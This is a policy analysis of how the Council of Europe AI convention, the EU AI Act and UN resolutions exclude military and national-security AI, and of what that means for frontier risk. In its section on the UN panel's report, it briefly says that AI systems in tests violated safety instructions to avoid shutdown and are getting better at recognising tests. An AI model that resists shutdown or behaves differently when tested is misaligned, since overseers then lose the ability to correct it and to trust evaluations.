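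The declaration does not depend on where a company has its headquarters. A Californian developer that sells its chatbot in Germany is placing an AI system on the EU market. Until the United States ratifies, this is probably the main way the convention could affect American models. Chinese developers would also be covered if they sold in the EU. China took no part in the negotiations, and according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), a non-member state in that position can join only by invitation, after the convention enters into force.

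The five states that reportedly wanted companies left out have all signed, but none has lodged a declaration. They can still lodge one when they ratify, so their signatures do not indicate which route they would take.

### Research on systems not yet available for use

Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe convention excludes "research and development activities" on AI systems that are "not yet made available for use", unless somebody carries out testing or similar activities in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exclusion applies to every party, and to public laboratories as well as companies.

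For many products, the research exclusion only delays the convention's effect. Paragraph 34 of the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report states that a system made available after such research must in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development. A company that plans to release a model therefore has a reason to document its work from the start. This requirement comes too late to prevent harm that occurs before release, and it does not apply to a model that the company never releases.

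The negotiators considered narrower and wider versions of the exclusion for research. In the Council of Europe's draft of December 2023, option A would have excluded research on any AI system, including systems already on the market, unless people tested or used them in risky ways. Option B would have kept research within the convention if systems were "designed, developed, used or decommissioned" in ways that could interfere with human rights, although a bracketed alternative mentioned only testing and use. Training a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon might have met the broader test, because training is part of development. In the final text, the exception to the exclusion covers only testing and "similar activities".

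The exclusion's effect on frontier risk depends on how the harm occurs. If thieves take the weights of an unreleased model from a badly protected server, Article 3(3) probably excludes the developer's security practices from the convention, because storing a model is not testing it. This would be true however much damage the thieves could do with the model.

Testing an unreleased system can bring it within the convention. For example, if a developer gave an unreleased agent access to the open internet, the agent could break into a hospital's records, so the test could clearly interfere with people's privacy. If the developer instead ran the test on computers with no outside connection, the exclusion would probably apply even to a very dangerous model, because the exception depends on how the developer conducts the test, not on what the model could do elsewhere. The case would be harder if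 the developer believed the system was isolated but the barrier was faulty, because the potential for interference would have existed from the start.

Use inside the company is the least clear case. A developer may let its engineers use a new model for everyday programming long before customers can buy it, and Article 3(3) does not specify to whom a system must be available. Employees who do ordinary work with the model look like users, but the company could describe the same work as research, particularly if they are using the model to build its successor. Neither the treaty nor the commentary on Article 3 settles which description applies.

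Article 3(3) leaves two other provisions intact. Article 13 is about safe innovation, including experiments in controlled environments. Article 25(2) provides for parties to exchange information about risks, including those that arise in research. A government that learned an unreleased model had a dangerous new capability would therefore have a treaty basis for warning other governments.

However, the government would first have to find out about the discovery. The convention's rules on documentation and risk assessment could supply that information, but they do not apply to the excluded research. A government might also treat the discovery as a matter of national security and use the exemption in Article 3(2) to keep it secret. That seems fairly likely for the most serious discoveries, because a US intelligence agency already helps write the guidance on incidents during training.

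### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The Council of Europe convention is not in force. A 23 October 2026 copy of the Dutch database lists 21 signatories and one ratification. *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (European Interest, 2026) reports that the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to a Council of Europe notice (2026), and Albania became the twenty-first signatory a month later. News coverage up to 1 December 2026 mentions no further ratification.

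According to Computer Weekly, the treaty enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately. The European Commission argued that the AI Act already covers most of what the convention covers, and under EU law such an overlap can give the EU the sole right to conclude an agreement. Unless more states sign, the three ratifications will have to come from the 15 other Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

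Several web pages wrongly state that the convention entered into force in 2025. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announces that the treaty has enough ratifications and will take effect that November. The update lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the ratifying states, but the Dutch database records no ratification by any of them, and France has not signed.

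The Hungarian business site Portfolio discusses the slow progress toward ratification, drawing on the work of Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer. Some of the delay is ordinary, since ratification can require a parliamentary vote and a review of domestic law. Governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would start work once the treaty was in force and could gradually develop shared expectations about how to regulate AI. They may also hesitate if competitors do not accept similar obligations. Meanwhile, signing lets a government show support with little commitment, though under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies.

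### An example: one developer's model, product and defence contract

Suppose the convention is in force and Norway has ratified it without changing its declaration. A Norwegian company is training a new model, sells a chatbot based on an earlier one, and has a contract to adapt its technology for the defence ministry.

| Activity | Provision | Does the convention apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the new model and testing it on isolated computers | Article 3(3) | No, until the company makes the model available |
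| Testing the new model on the open internet | Exception in Article 3(3), then Article 3(1)(b) | Yes, if the test could interfere with human rights |
| Selling the chatbot to businesses and the public | Article 3(1)(b) | Yes, and Norway applies Chapters II to VI |
| Running the chatbot for a city's benefits office | Article 3(1)(a) | Yes, whatever the declaration says |
| Adapting a model to plan air strikes for the ministry | Article 3(4) | No |

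If the company were Ukrainian, the chatbot sold to the public would come under whatever "other appropriate measures" Ukraine had taken. The company's work for the benefits office would be treated the same way in both countries, because neither can choose lighter rules for a company that acts on behalf of a public authority.

Without the defence exclusion in Article 3(4), the defence contract would also belong in that category, because the company works on behalf of the ministry, which is a public authority. Norway would then have to apply the convention in full, which is its strictest requirement. Under the exclusion, the convention does not apply to the contract.

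If the ministry's system shares a base model with the chatbot, the convention covers the development of that model, as with the face-matching model in the border example. The later work on air strikes stays outside the convention, but any safety testing that Norway requires for the chatbot should also benefit the ministry.

The company could also train a separate model solely for the ministry. Article 3(3) would exclude most of the research, and Article 3(4) would exclude the finished system, so the convention might never apply to that model. Even a test on the open internet would probably be excluded as a matter relating to national defence. If the same engineers ran an identical test of the commercial model on the same computers, Norway would have to address the risks of that test.

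## The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU will apply the Council of Europe convention largely through this Act, which is far more detailed than the convention and binds companies directly in all 27 member states. The Act bans certain practices, sets requirements for systems that pose a high risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. The exclusion mentions systems but not models, so it is hard to apply to frontier risk.

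### The exclusive-purpose test

Article 2(3), reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes an AI system from the Act insofar as it is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a company places it on the market or somebody puts it into service or uses it. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities".

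Placing a system on the market means supplying it commercially in the EU for the first time, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it to a customer for first use or starting to use one's own system. Without the exclusion, the Act would therefore cover software that an army wrote for itself. Article 2(3) also excludes some systems that nobody has supplied in the EU. For example, the Act does not apply if an American company analyses satellite images on its own computers and sends the results to a European army that uses them only for military purposes.

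The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) confirm that private companies working for a government can benefit from the exclusion. By the same logic, a defence ministry is not automatically exempt. Software that ranks applicants for jobs in the ministry's canteen, for example, hardly serves a military purpose, although the ministry could argue that it does if the canteen is on a secure site.

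Unlike the convention's permissive exemption for national security, this exclusion applies automatically in every member state. It is also not self-judging, because Article 2(3) has no phrase such as "it considers", and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has the final say on what the Act means. A government that applied the exclusion too broadly could lose in court, which is very unlikely under the convention.

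The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left the military exclusion in Article 2(3) as it was in 2024. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and adds a paragraph 13 on overlaps with product safety law.

### Systems with two purposes

Recital 24 explains how to treat a system with both military and civilian uses, which Article 2(3) does not. The recital is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the Act but does not bind anyone by itself.

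A company that sells a system for both an excluded purpose and another one, such as policing, must comply with the Act. The face-matching software in the earlier border example would be covered, because the police are among its customers. But the intelligence service could use the software for its own searches without following the Act. According to the closing sentences of the recital, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, the Act should not affect anyone's ability to use such a system for national security or defence. These sentences also exclude the military use of a system sold only for civilian purposes.

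Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that companies supplying both security and other customers will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. This seems overstated, since a company can sell one compliant system to everybody. It needs a second version only if the security customer wants something that the Act forbids or makes expensive. Vogiatzoglou also doubts that systems built solely for national security would be profitable, which suggests that many suppliers will choose the single version. This doubt may apply less to systems for armies, which can place very large orders.

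The Act can also apply in the reverse case, when a military system is later used for civilian purposes. Under Recital 24, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act applies if the system is used "temporarily or permanently" outside the excluded purposes, and whoever uses it this way must make sure that it complies. For example, if an army lent a surveillance drone to the police for a weekend, the Act would cover that weekend's use.

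Critics think this comes too late. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Besliu (2026) reports that Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi thinks regulators can no longer fully examine how developers collected the data or trained the model. Besliu adds that developers may train military systems on classified or biased data. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warns that such systems may fail to meet EU standards if they are later put to civilian use. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards that are mandatory in practice. Those standards could well make a system reliable, but they were presumably not designed to protect civilians from discrimination.

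The EU funds military systems that could later move into civilian use. One project, led by the Spanish company Indra with €13.5 million from the European Defence Fund, is developing software to manage cyber incidents on military networks. Indra also sells AI for both defence and civil infrastructure. Besliu finds that no EU institution has authority to track what happens to such systems after the funding ends. If a power company later used one, regulators might learn of it only from that company.

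The 2026 amendments temporarily widened the gap by postponing the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some categories and August 2028 for others. Until those requirements apply, a military system that moved into a high-risk civilian use would mainly have to avoid the practices that the Act bans.

### How the exclusion grew

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. It did not mention national security. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the European Union, circulated a compromise text that justified the military exclusion by referring to the use of lethal force under EU and national defence policies.

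ECNL (2022) found that this explanation left unclear whether the exclusion covered a company that developed a military product without a government order, and whether activities without lethal force, such as peacekeeping and conflict prevention, counted as military. The final text resolves the first question, because the exclusion covers systems placed on the market exclusively for military purposes, whether or not anyone ordered them. It only partly resolves the second. Peacekeeping by soldiers is surely a military or defence purpose, but a foreign ministry's software for predicting civil wars might not be.

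The member states' common position of December 2022 made the exclusion much wider than the Commission had proposed. It added defence and national security, applied the exclusion to any type of entity, and dropped the word "exclusively". Parliament's position of June 2023 kept the Commission's narrower wording. Parliament and the member states settled the matter late in their final negotiations, as Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article recounts. Their agreement kept the member states' longer list of purposes and the phrase about entities, but restored "exclusively".

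The opening sentence of *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) still lacks the word "exclusively". Much like the governments' version, it would exclude systems "if, and insofar as" they serve military, defence or national security purposes. A government could cite this sentence to argue for a broader exclusion, but the argument is weak. An article prevails over a recital, and the rest of the recital clearly puts systems with both excluded and non-excluded purposes within the Act.

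The word "exclusively", which Parliament won, is important for commercial AI. Without it, a developer with one military customer might have claimed that its work for that customer was outside the Act from the start, including the design of a product it also sold to hospitals. But Parliament gave way on intelligence services. The Act does not stop a company from selling an intelligence agency a tool that builds a face database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, which it bans for other customers.

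### Article 4(2) and the surveillance judgments

Recital 24 bases the exclusion of military, defence and national security purposes on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which reserves national security to the member states. For national security, it also cites the operational needs of national security work. For military and defence purposes, it also cites the common EU defence policy and public international law, which it considers the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This is the familiar argument that military questions belong in another forum, although the recital does not name one.

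The CJEU has read Article 4(2) more narrowly than governments would like. The Court held that a national measure to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable", a passage that the European Commission quotes in its guidelines. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on laws that required telecoms companies to keep customer data, the Court also said that a state's own security activities may fall outside EU law, but that EU law still applies when the state imposes obligations on private companies in a field the EU regulates.

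Governments responded in 2021 by proposing a security exclusion for both public and private bodies in a planned regulation on electronic privacy. The AI Act uses almost the same wording. Vogiatzoglou argues in the Verfassungsblog article that the Act's exclusion contradicts the Court's case law because it covers private companies as well as the state. She considers that case law part of the EU's primary law, which outranks an ordinary regulation, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

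A fairly strong reply is that the Court's principle stops a government from escaping EU rules that would otherwise apply to it, but in the AI Act, Parliament and the governments decided not to make rules for these systems. The Court's reasoning, at least as Vogiatzoglou presents it, does not oblige the EU to regulate every company that supplies an intelligence service. The exclusion is therefore probably valid, even for contractors.

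However, the same reply weakens the legal basis given in the recital. If EU law can apply to private companies despite Article 4(2), the EU chose to exclude them although the treaty did not require it. In that case, the EU could bring military suppliers within the Act by an ordinary amendment, without changing its treaties, whereas the Council of Europe would have to amend its Statute before it could regulate defence.

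The judgments also limit what governments can call national security. The Court defines it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including against terrorism. It does not cover road safety or the administration of justice. It also differs from *public security*, which police forces ordinarily handle, because a threat to national security is more serious and specific than the general risk of crime and unrest. This distinction is difficult to apply to software because a developer has to know which rules apply before it sells a system, and nobody can know at that point how serious the threats will be.

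Data protection law remains a separate safeguard. Vogiatzoglou concludes that EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply when an intelligence service's system uses personal data that an internet provider or the police collected. This helps people whose data the system uses, but does little about a model that could help someone make a weapon.

### Four models and one defence ministry

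The duties on general-purpose models are the part of the Act closest to frontier risk. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which includes loss of control over the model, must also evaluate them, report incidents and protect them adequately against cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from August 2026, and models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

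Suppose a European developer has a model with systemic risk and a defence ministry wants to use it. The answer depends on how the ministry gets the model:

| Model | Do the systemic-risk duties bind the developer? |
|---|---|
| Sold commercially, with the ministry as one customer | Yes |
| Commercial model adapted for the ministry | Yes for the original; unclear for the adapted version |
| Built by the company only for the ministry | Unclear |
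| Trained by the ministry itself | Probably not |

The developer of the *commercial model* has to evaluate and protect it because it is on the EU market, even if one of its customers is a military. The Act excludes the ministry's own use, which complicates incident reporting. If the model caused serious damage while the ministry was using it to plan supply convoys, the developer's duty to report would seem to apply, since that duty covers the model regardless of who the customer is. But the Act would not require the ministry to tell the developer what had happened, and secrecy rules might prevent it from doing so.

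Much depends on what the developer changes in the *adapted version*. Besliu reports that the American developer Anthropic resisted pressure from the US Department of Defense to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. If a European developer agreed to such a request, its tests of the original model would be a poor guide to how the adapted one behaves. If the ministry uses the adapted version only for military purposes, the finished system is excluded, but Article 2(3) does not settle whether the altered model inside it needs a new evaluation.

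Security is a similar problem. The developer must protect the original weights on its own servers. The ministry may hold a copy with most of the same abilities, so its theft could do similar harm, but the Act gives regulators no clear power to check how well the ministry guards it.

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems", whereas the research exclusions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover "AI systems or AI models". This difference matters when a company builds a general-purpose model only for a ministry. The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, and selling one to a ministry under contract looks like a commercial supply. The Commission's test for a general-purpose model does not depend on the number of customers. On a literal reading, the company would have to evaluate the model and report incidents to the Commission, even though the system that the ministry runs on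 it was excluded.

Governments would resist that reading. They could argue that Article 2(3) also protects their powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. They could also argue that it makes little sense to exclude a weapon's software but regulate the model inside it, and that the missing words may be an oversight. A court might well agree, particularly if the company delivered the model as part of a complete military system. However, the drafters named models in two other paragraphs of the same article, and the 2026 amendments did not add them here.

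If the ministry trains the model itself, even the literal reading would not bring it under the Act. Nobody supplies the model commercially, so nobody places it on the market, and the Act's definition of putting into service covers only AI systems, not models. A government could therefore avoid the dispute over the wording by hiring a company's engineers instead of buying its model.

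## UN General Assembly resolutions limited to the non-military domain

The UN General Assembly has limited its main resolutions on AI to non-military uses, although it also has the power to address military matters. The limit appears in resolutions 78/265 and 78/311 of 2024 and in resolution 79/325 of August 2025. These resolutions do not bind states, so they would impose no legal duties on armed forces even without the limit. The limit matters more for two bodies that the Assembly created in 2025, a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance, because it restricts what they can work on.

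### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the work on resolution 78/265, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024, without a vote according to the Assembly's record. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), names 55 sponsoring states, including the United States but not China. More states joined before the adoption. *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) counts more than 120 co-sponsors besides the United States, and *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* (ABC News) lists China among them.

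The limit is part of a definition in the preamble, the opening part of the resolution that sets out its background and reasons. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", which recurs throughout the resolution, "refers to artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain".

The limit is awkwardly placed because the numbered paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's recommendations, do not always use the defined phrase. Paragraph 5 calls on all member states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". A human rights lawyer could argue that this covers an army's surveillance software, since the sentence refers simply to AI systems. Most governments would reply that the whole resolution is about civilian AI, which is probably how they understood it when they agreed to it.

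Some of the recommendations are relevant to frontier risk. In paragraph 6 of the draft resolution, the UN General Assembly encourages states to support testing for risks before deployment, reporting of incidents and misuse, and better physical security for AI systems. The EU's AI Act requires similar measures from developers of the most capable models. The Assembly's recommendations don't cover a model that a defence ministry trains for itself, because the resolution is limited to the non-military domain.

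JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024) reports that China introduced resolution 78/311. According to ABC News, the resolution had more than 140 sponsors and US support. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again without a vote, according to the Assembly's record.

The adopted text of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) also has the limit in its preamble, but there it describes the whole resolution. The preamble says that the resolution "focuses on" cooperation "in the non-military domain" and "does not touch" military AI. The argument about paragraph 5 of the American resolution would therefore not work here.

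Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. The Assembly encourages training courses, technology transfer and joint research laboratories, but this kind of help is hard to keep civilian. An engineer who learns to train models in a joint laboratory may later work for an army, and the resolution contains no condition against that. The resolution discusses only the non-military domain, but it does not restrict what states do with the help they receive.

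### Separate places in the Pact for the Future

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad political agreement on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. The Pact's chapter on international peace and security includes a commitment to keep assessing the risks of military AI. The Compact contains the decision to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, according to the United Nations' account of the panel's origins.

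The two AI bodies thus came out of a civilian agreement before anyone had drafted their terms of reference. It was still unclear how far this would restrict them. For instance, a panel studying cyber attacks would have an obvious scientific reason to consider attacks by armed forces, and the parent agreement's focus on civilian technology would not clearly prevent this.

### How the limit changed in the drafts of resolution 79/325

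Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the terms of the two bodies. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, writes that the negotiations lasted eight months and that governments invited civil society, academia and industry only twice, for a couple of hours each time. The other consultations were closed. The Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025, and its record again shows no vote.

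Three of the working drafts are public. In each of them, and in the adopted resolution, the limit is in the first paragraph of the preamble, but its wording changed considerably:

| Text | What the limit applies to | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision | The Global Digital Compact | Actions "to be undertaken in the non-military domain" |
| Third revision | The resolution | "does not touch" military AI |
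| Fourth revision | The resolution and the activities of both bodies | "limited to the non-military domain" |
| Adopted text | The resolution and the activities of both bodies | "limited to the non-military domain" |

The wording in the UN General Assembly's second revision only describes another document, the Compact. If that wording had been kept, the panel could have published a chapter on military AI, and a government that objected could have argued only that the chapter did not fit the Compact's character.

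The UN General Assembly's third revision repeats the language of the Chinese-led resolution almost word for word. A government could have cited this language to argue that the Assembly had not authorised any military work. The panel could reasonably have replied that its task under the resolution was to assess the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, without exceptions, and that a statement about what a resolution covers does not obviously restrict what scientists may study under it.

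The fourth revision of the UN General Assembly resolution rules out that answer by naming "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". It also replaces "focuses on" with "limited to", which leaves much less room for side topics. If a delegate in the Dialogue raises military drones, another can now object that the mandate excludes the subject, without discussing drones. Opponents of production limits used the same kind of objection in the plastics talks, where the mandate was far less clear.

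The limit to the non-military domain still appears only in the preamble of the adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), not in its 12 numbered paragraphs. Like a recital in the AI Act, a preamble is not binding by itself. But a court is unlikely to rule on the matter, and the Assembly has other ways to enforce the limit. It appoints the panel's members, questions the co-chairs up to twice a year, and may decide at its eighty-second session whether the terms of reference should continue, so a panel that ignored the limit would risk not being renewed.

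According to the same sentence, the resolution and the bodies' activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". Read literally, this would stop the panel from mentioning that armies buy AI chips. It more likely means that "artificial intelligence" refers only to civilian AI throughout the resolution, but a government could cite the literal meaning to object to a passing reference to military AI.

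A less noticeable change, in paragraph 8, probably increased the effect of the limit to the non-military domain. The third revision of the UN General Assembly's text provided for a further resolution on AI governance, negotiated under facilitators whom the Assembly's president would appoint. Governments could have given that resolution its own scope. The fourth revision replaced it with a negotiated declaration. Under the adopted text, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will instead hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These consultations are the closest the process comes to a negotiation. They seem to be an activity of the Dialogue, to which the limit applies, because the Dialogue's co-chairs will run them.

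The published drafts do not show who asked for the wider limit or why. Rahimi-Midani mentions the positions of Iran, the United States and China on other points, but does not attribute this change to any state. The third revision's similarity to China's resolution is weak evidence of who proposed the change, because every government had accepted that language a year earlier and any delegation could have suggested reusing it. States with large military AI programmes had a motive to keep an independent panel away from them. Developing countries may have wanted to prevent a dispute over weapons from distracting both bodies from access to the technology. Both explanations are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either.

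### Loss of control, cyber attack and biological weapons in the panel's first report

The panel has 40 members, including experts from the United States, China and Russia, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In July 2026, they presented its first findings, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel describes its role as scientific, not political, and makes no policy recommendations.

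The panel discusses loss of control at length, warning that the risk grows as developers give AI agents more freedom to act and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. It reports laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising tests, which makes the tests less reliable. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and the panel thinks loss of control would become more likely if using AI to develop AI sped up progress.

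The exclusion of military AI seems to have had little effect on the panel's findings on this subject. They are about how models behave, so they apply equally to a similar model in a defence laboratory. The exclusion would matter more if the panel wanted to know who is building such models. The panel reports that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, but the resolution leaves it little room to survey military programmes.

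The United Nations panel also discusses cyber attacks at length, focusing largely on Anthropic's Mythos model. It reports that advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in widely used software in a few weeks of testing. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely by sending it two malformed packets. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox web browser rose from about 20–30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. On a standard test of agents' ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities, the best success rate reached 83.1%, up from 22.6% a year earlier.

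The panel calls this a dual-use problem because defenders can repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. It is vaguer about the attackers, mentioning criminals and "bad actors", and its main passages on cyber attack do not discuss operations by armed forces or intelligence services. This is a large omission because governments have the money and staff to make good use of a model that finds unknown flaws.

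The non-military limit only partly explains this omission. It clearly excludes a military cyber command but probably not a civilian intelligence agency, whose operations the panel could have discussed. The panel may have left them out because public evidence is scarce, or because its members did not want a dispute with governments in their first report.

The panel gives biological weapons much less space, and its wording follows the non-military boundary quite closely. It refers to possible help for "private actors in the proliferation of biological or other threats", and its list of evidence gaps includes malicious use of chemical and biological technologies "by non-State actors". It finds that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use a bioengineered agent, but that the extent of the risk remains uncertain.

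Words such as "private" and "non-State" exclude government weapons programmes from the discussion. This makes sense if the main worry is that a chatbot could give a beginner the knowledge of a trained biologist. A state programme already has trained biologists, laboratories and money, so what it might gain from a frontier model is a different scientific question. Studying that question could have taught the panel something about expert users, but it would probably fall outside the panel's mandate.

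The panel had more freedom to address domestic surveillance because the Assembly's limit covers only military uses. The United Nations' preliminary report warns that AI has expanded the capacity to monitor whole populations, and that both governments and businesses can use it for social control. Under the Council of Europe convention, a government could exempt much of this activity by classifying it as national security. The Assembly's limit has no such exemption, so the panel can examine a civilian security service that scans faces in a city square.

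The panel also argues that coordinated international action on shared standards could help avoid a race to the bottom caused by competition "between corporations and countries". Competition between countries obviously includes military competition, but the panel does not name it or discuss how much it contributes to the pressure.

In a closed discussion that the Brookings Institution held in July 2026, several participants credited the panel with extending the UN's attention beyond capacity-building to safety and security. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) summarises their views without naming them. The three subjects above support this assessment, because each can cause very large harm and the panel found a way to discuss all of them as civilian problems.

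### The Geneva Dialogue and its co-chairs' summary

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Officials had explained at a press briefing beforehand that military uses were outside its mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries.

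One of the four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The United Nations linked it to the resolution's items on the development of such systems and on the compatibility of different countries' rules. Frontier risk fits under that theme, so delegates could discuss cyber attacks by criminals or loss of control over a commercial model without challenging the resolution's non-military limit.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, challenged the non-military limit in his opening speech. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session, he said that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but that "AI does not respect that line". He said the same models and chips had moved onto battlefields. He called for a ban on weapons that select and attack people without human control, which states were already discussing in separate talks.

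In the same speech he asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He did not say whether these would apply to systems used by militaries. If civilians and militaries use the same models, as he said, a baseline for civilian users alone would not cover some of the riskiest copies.

Guterres could raise the military problem because an opening speech is not binding. Delegates may not have been able to negotiate on the issue, but the speech suggests that organisers were not applying the words "do not refer to" literally.

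After the meeting, the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI could do much for sustainable development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit.
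- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four areas mentions cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of control, though the first refers to risks in general. CADE lists similar recurring themes, centred on capacity, human rights, children and cooperation.

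Governments' other priorities explain this better than the military limit does. The limit did not exclude these subjects, and the panel had just presented delegates with evidence on all three in a form that fitted the mandate. In the months before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

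The result was also a list of points on which views seemed to converge, and governments agree more easily on the need to protect children than on how to test frontier models. The United States, where many of these models come from, took part only at working level. Its representative emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

The limit may still have affected who attended. If a meeting cannot discuss military matters, a government has little reason to send defence ministry officials, who may know the most about state cyber operations or biological threats. Diplomats and digital ministries would then set the agenda based on what they know. There is no public evidence of how much this happened in Geneva.

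The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the Assembly has so far mandated only that one further meeting, while the panel's members have three-year terms. Governments therefore have limited time to agree on the "common understandings" of paragraph 8, and a dispute over the meaning of "non-military" could take up much of it.

### Consensus and the work of disarmament bodies

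Supporters of the limit can point out that all three resolutions passed without a vote. In 2024 the United States and China each backed the other's text, even though they are rivals in AI. A resolution that covered military programmes would have had a much harder time, and a single objection would have forced a vote.

This argument is plausible, but it is hard to test because governments did not try a broader text in public. The value of the consensus is also uncertain, because a resolution that only encourages states to act commits them to very little, and their agreement to it is weak evidence of what they would accept in a treaty. But the panel needs broad acceptance more than a treaty would, because it could not provide a common body of evidence if a major power rejected its findings in advance.

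Limiting the panel to the non-military domain may also have protected its independence. According to Rahimi-Midani, Iran said during the negotiations that the selection of experts should "remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and other governments quietly agreed. They would have had much more reason to insist on this if the experts were going to examine their armed forces. The adopted resolution instead lets the Secretary-General recommend members after an open call, although the Assembly appoints them. For a scientific body, protecting independence seems a better reason for the limit than consensus alone.

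Another argument is that military questions need people with arms control experience, and the UN already has bodies where they work. The division between civilian and military AI has some substance here. When the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that the military side of AI was also very important and that China broadly supported an initiative for a separate resolution on it, ABC News reported. The Assembly adopted one that December. The Secretary-General has since submitted a substantive report on the subject, with member states' views in an annex, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

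The Council of Europe's negotiators made no comparable arrangement when they excluded defence, even though civil society groups suggested one. But the argument also holds only if the disarmament bodies cover what the civilian bodies leave out. Discussions limited to how soldiers use AI in targeting would still omit how a defence ministry tests a frontier model or guards its weights.

### The missing line between civilian and military models

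In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, criticises the March 2024 resolution's distinction between military and civilian AI. It considers blanket exemptions for national security or the military inconsistent with international law, and thinks that demands for safe and trustworthy AI should apply to armies at least as much as to civilians. It also objects that there is no standard for telling military from civilian AI, especially for dual-use systems.

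The legal objection to this resolution is the weakest. The Assembly declined to make recommendations about armies, but it did not exempt them from any existing rule, and it reaffirmed international law in general in the same text. An army that used AI to commit a war crime could not cite the words "non-military domain" as a defense.

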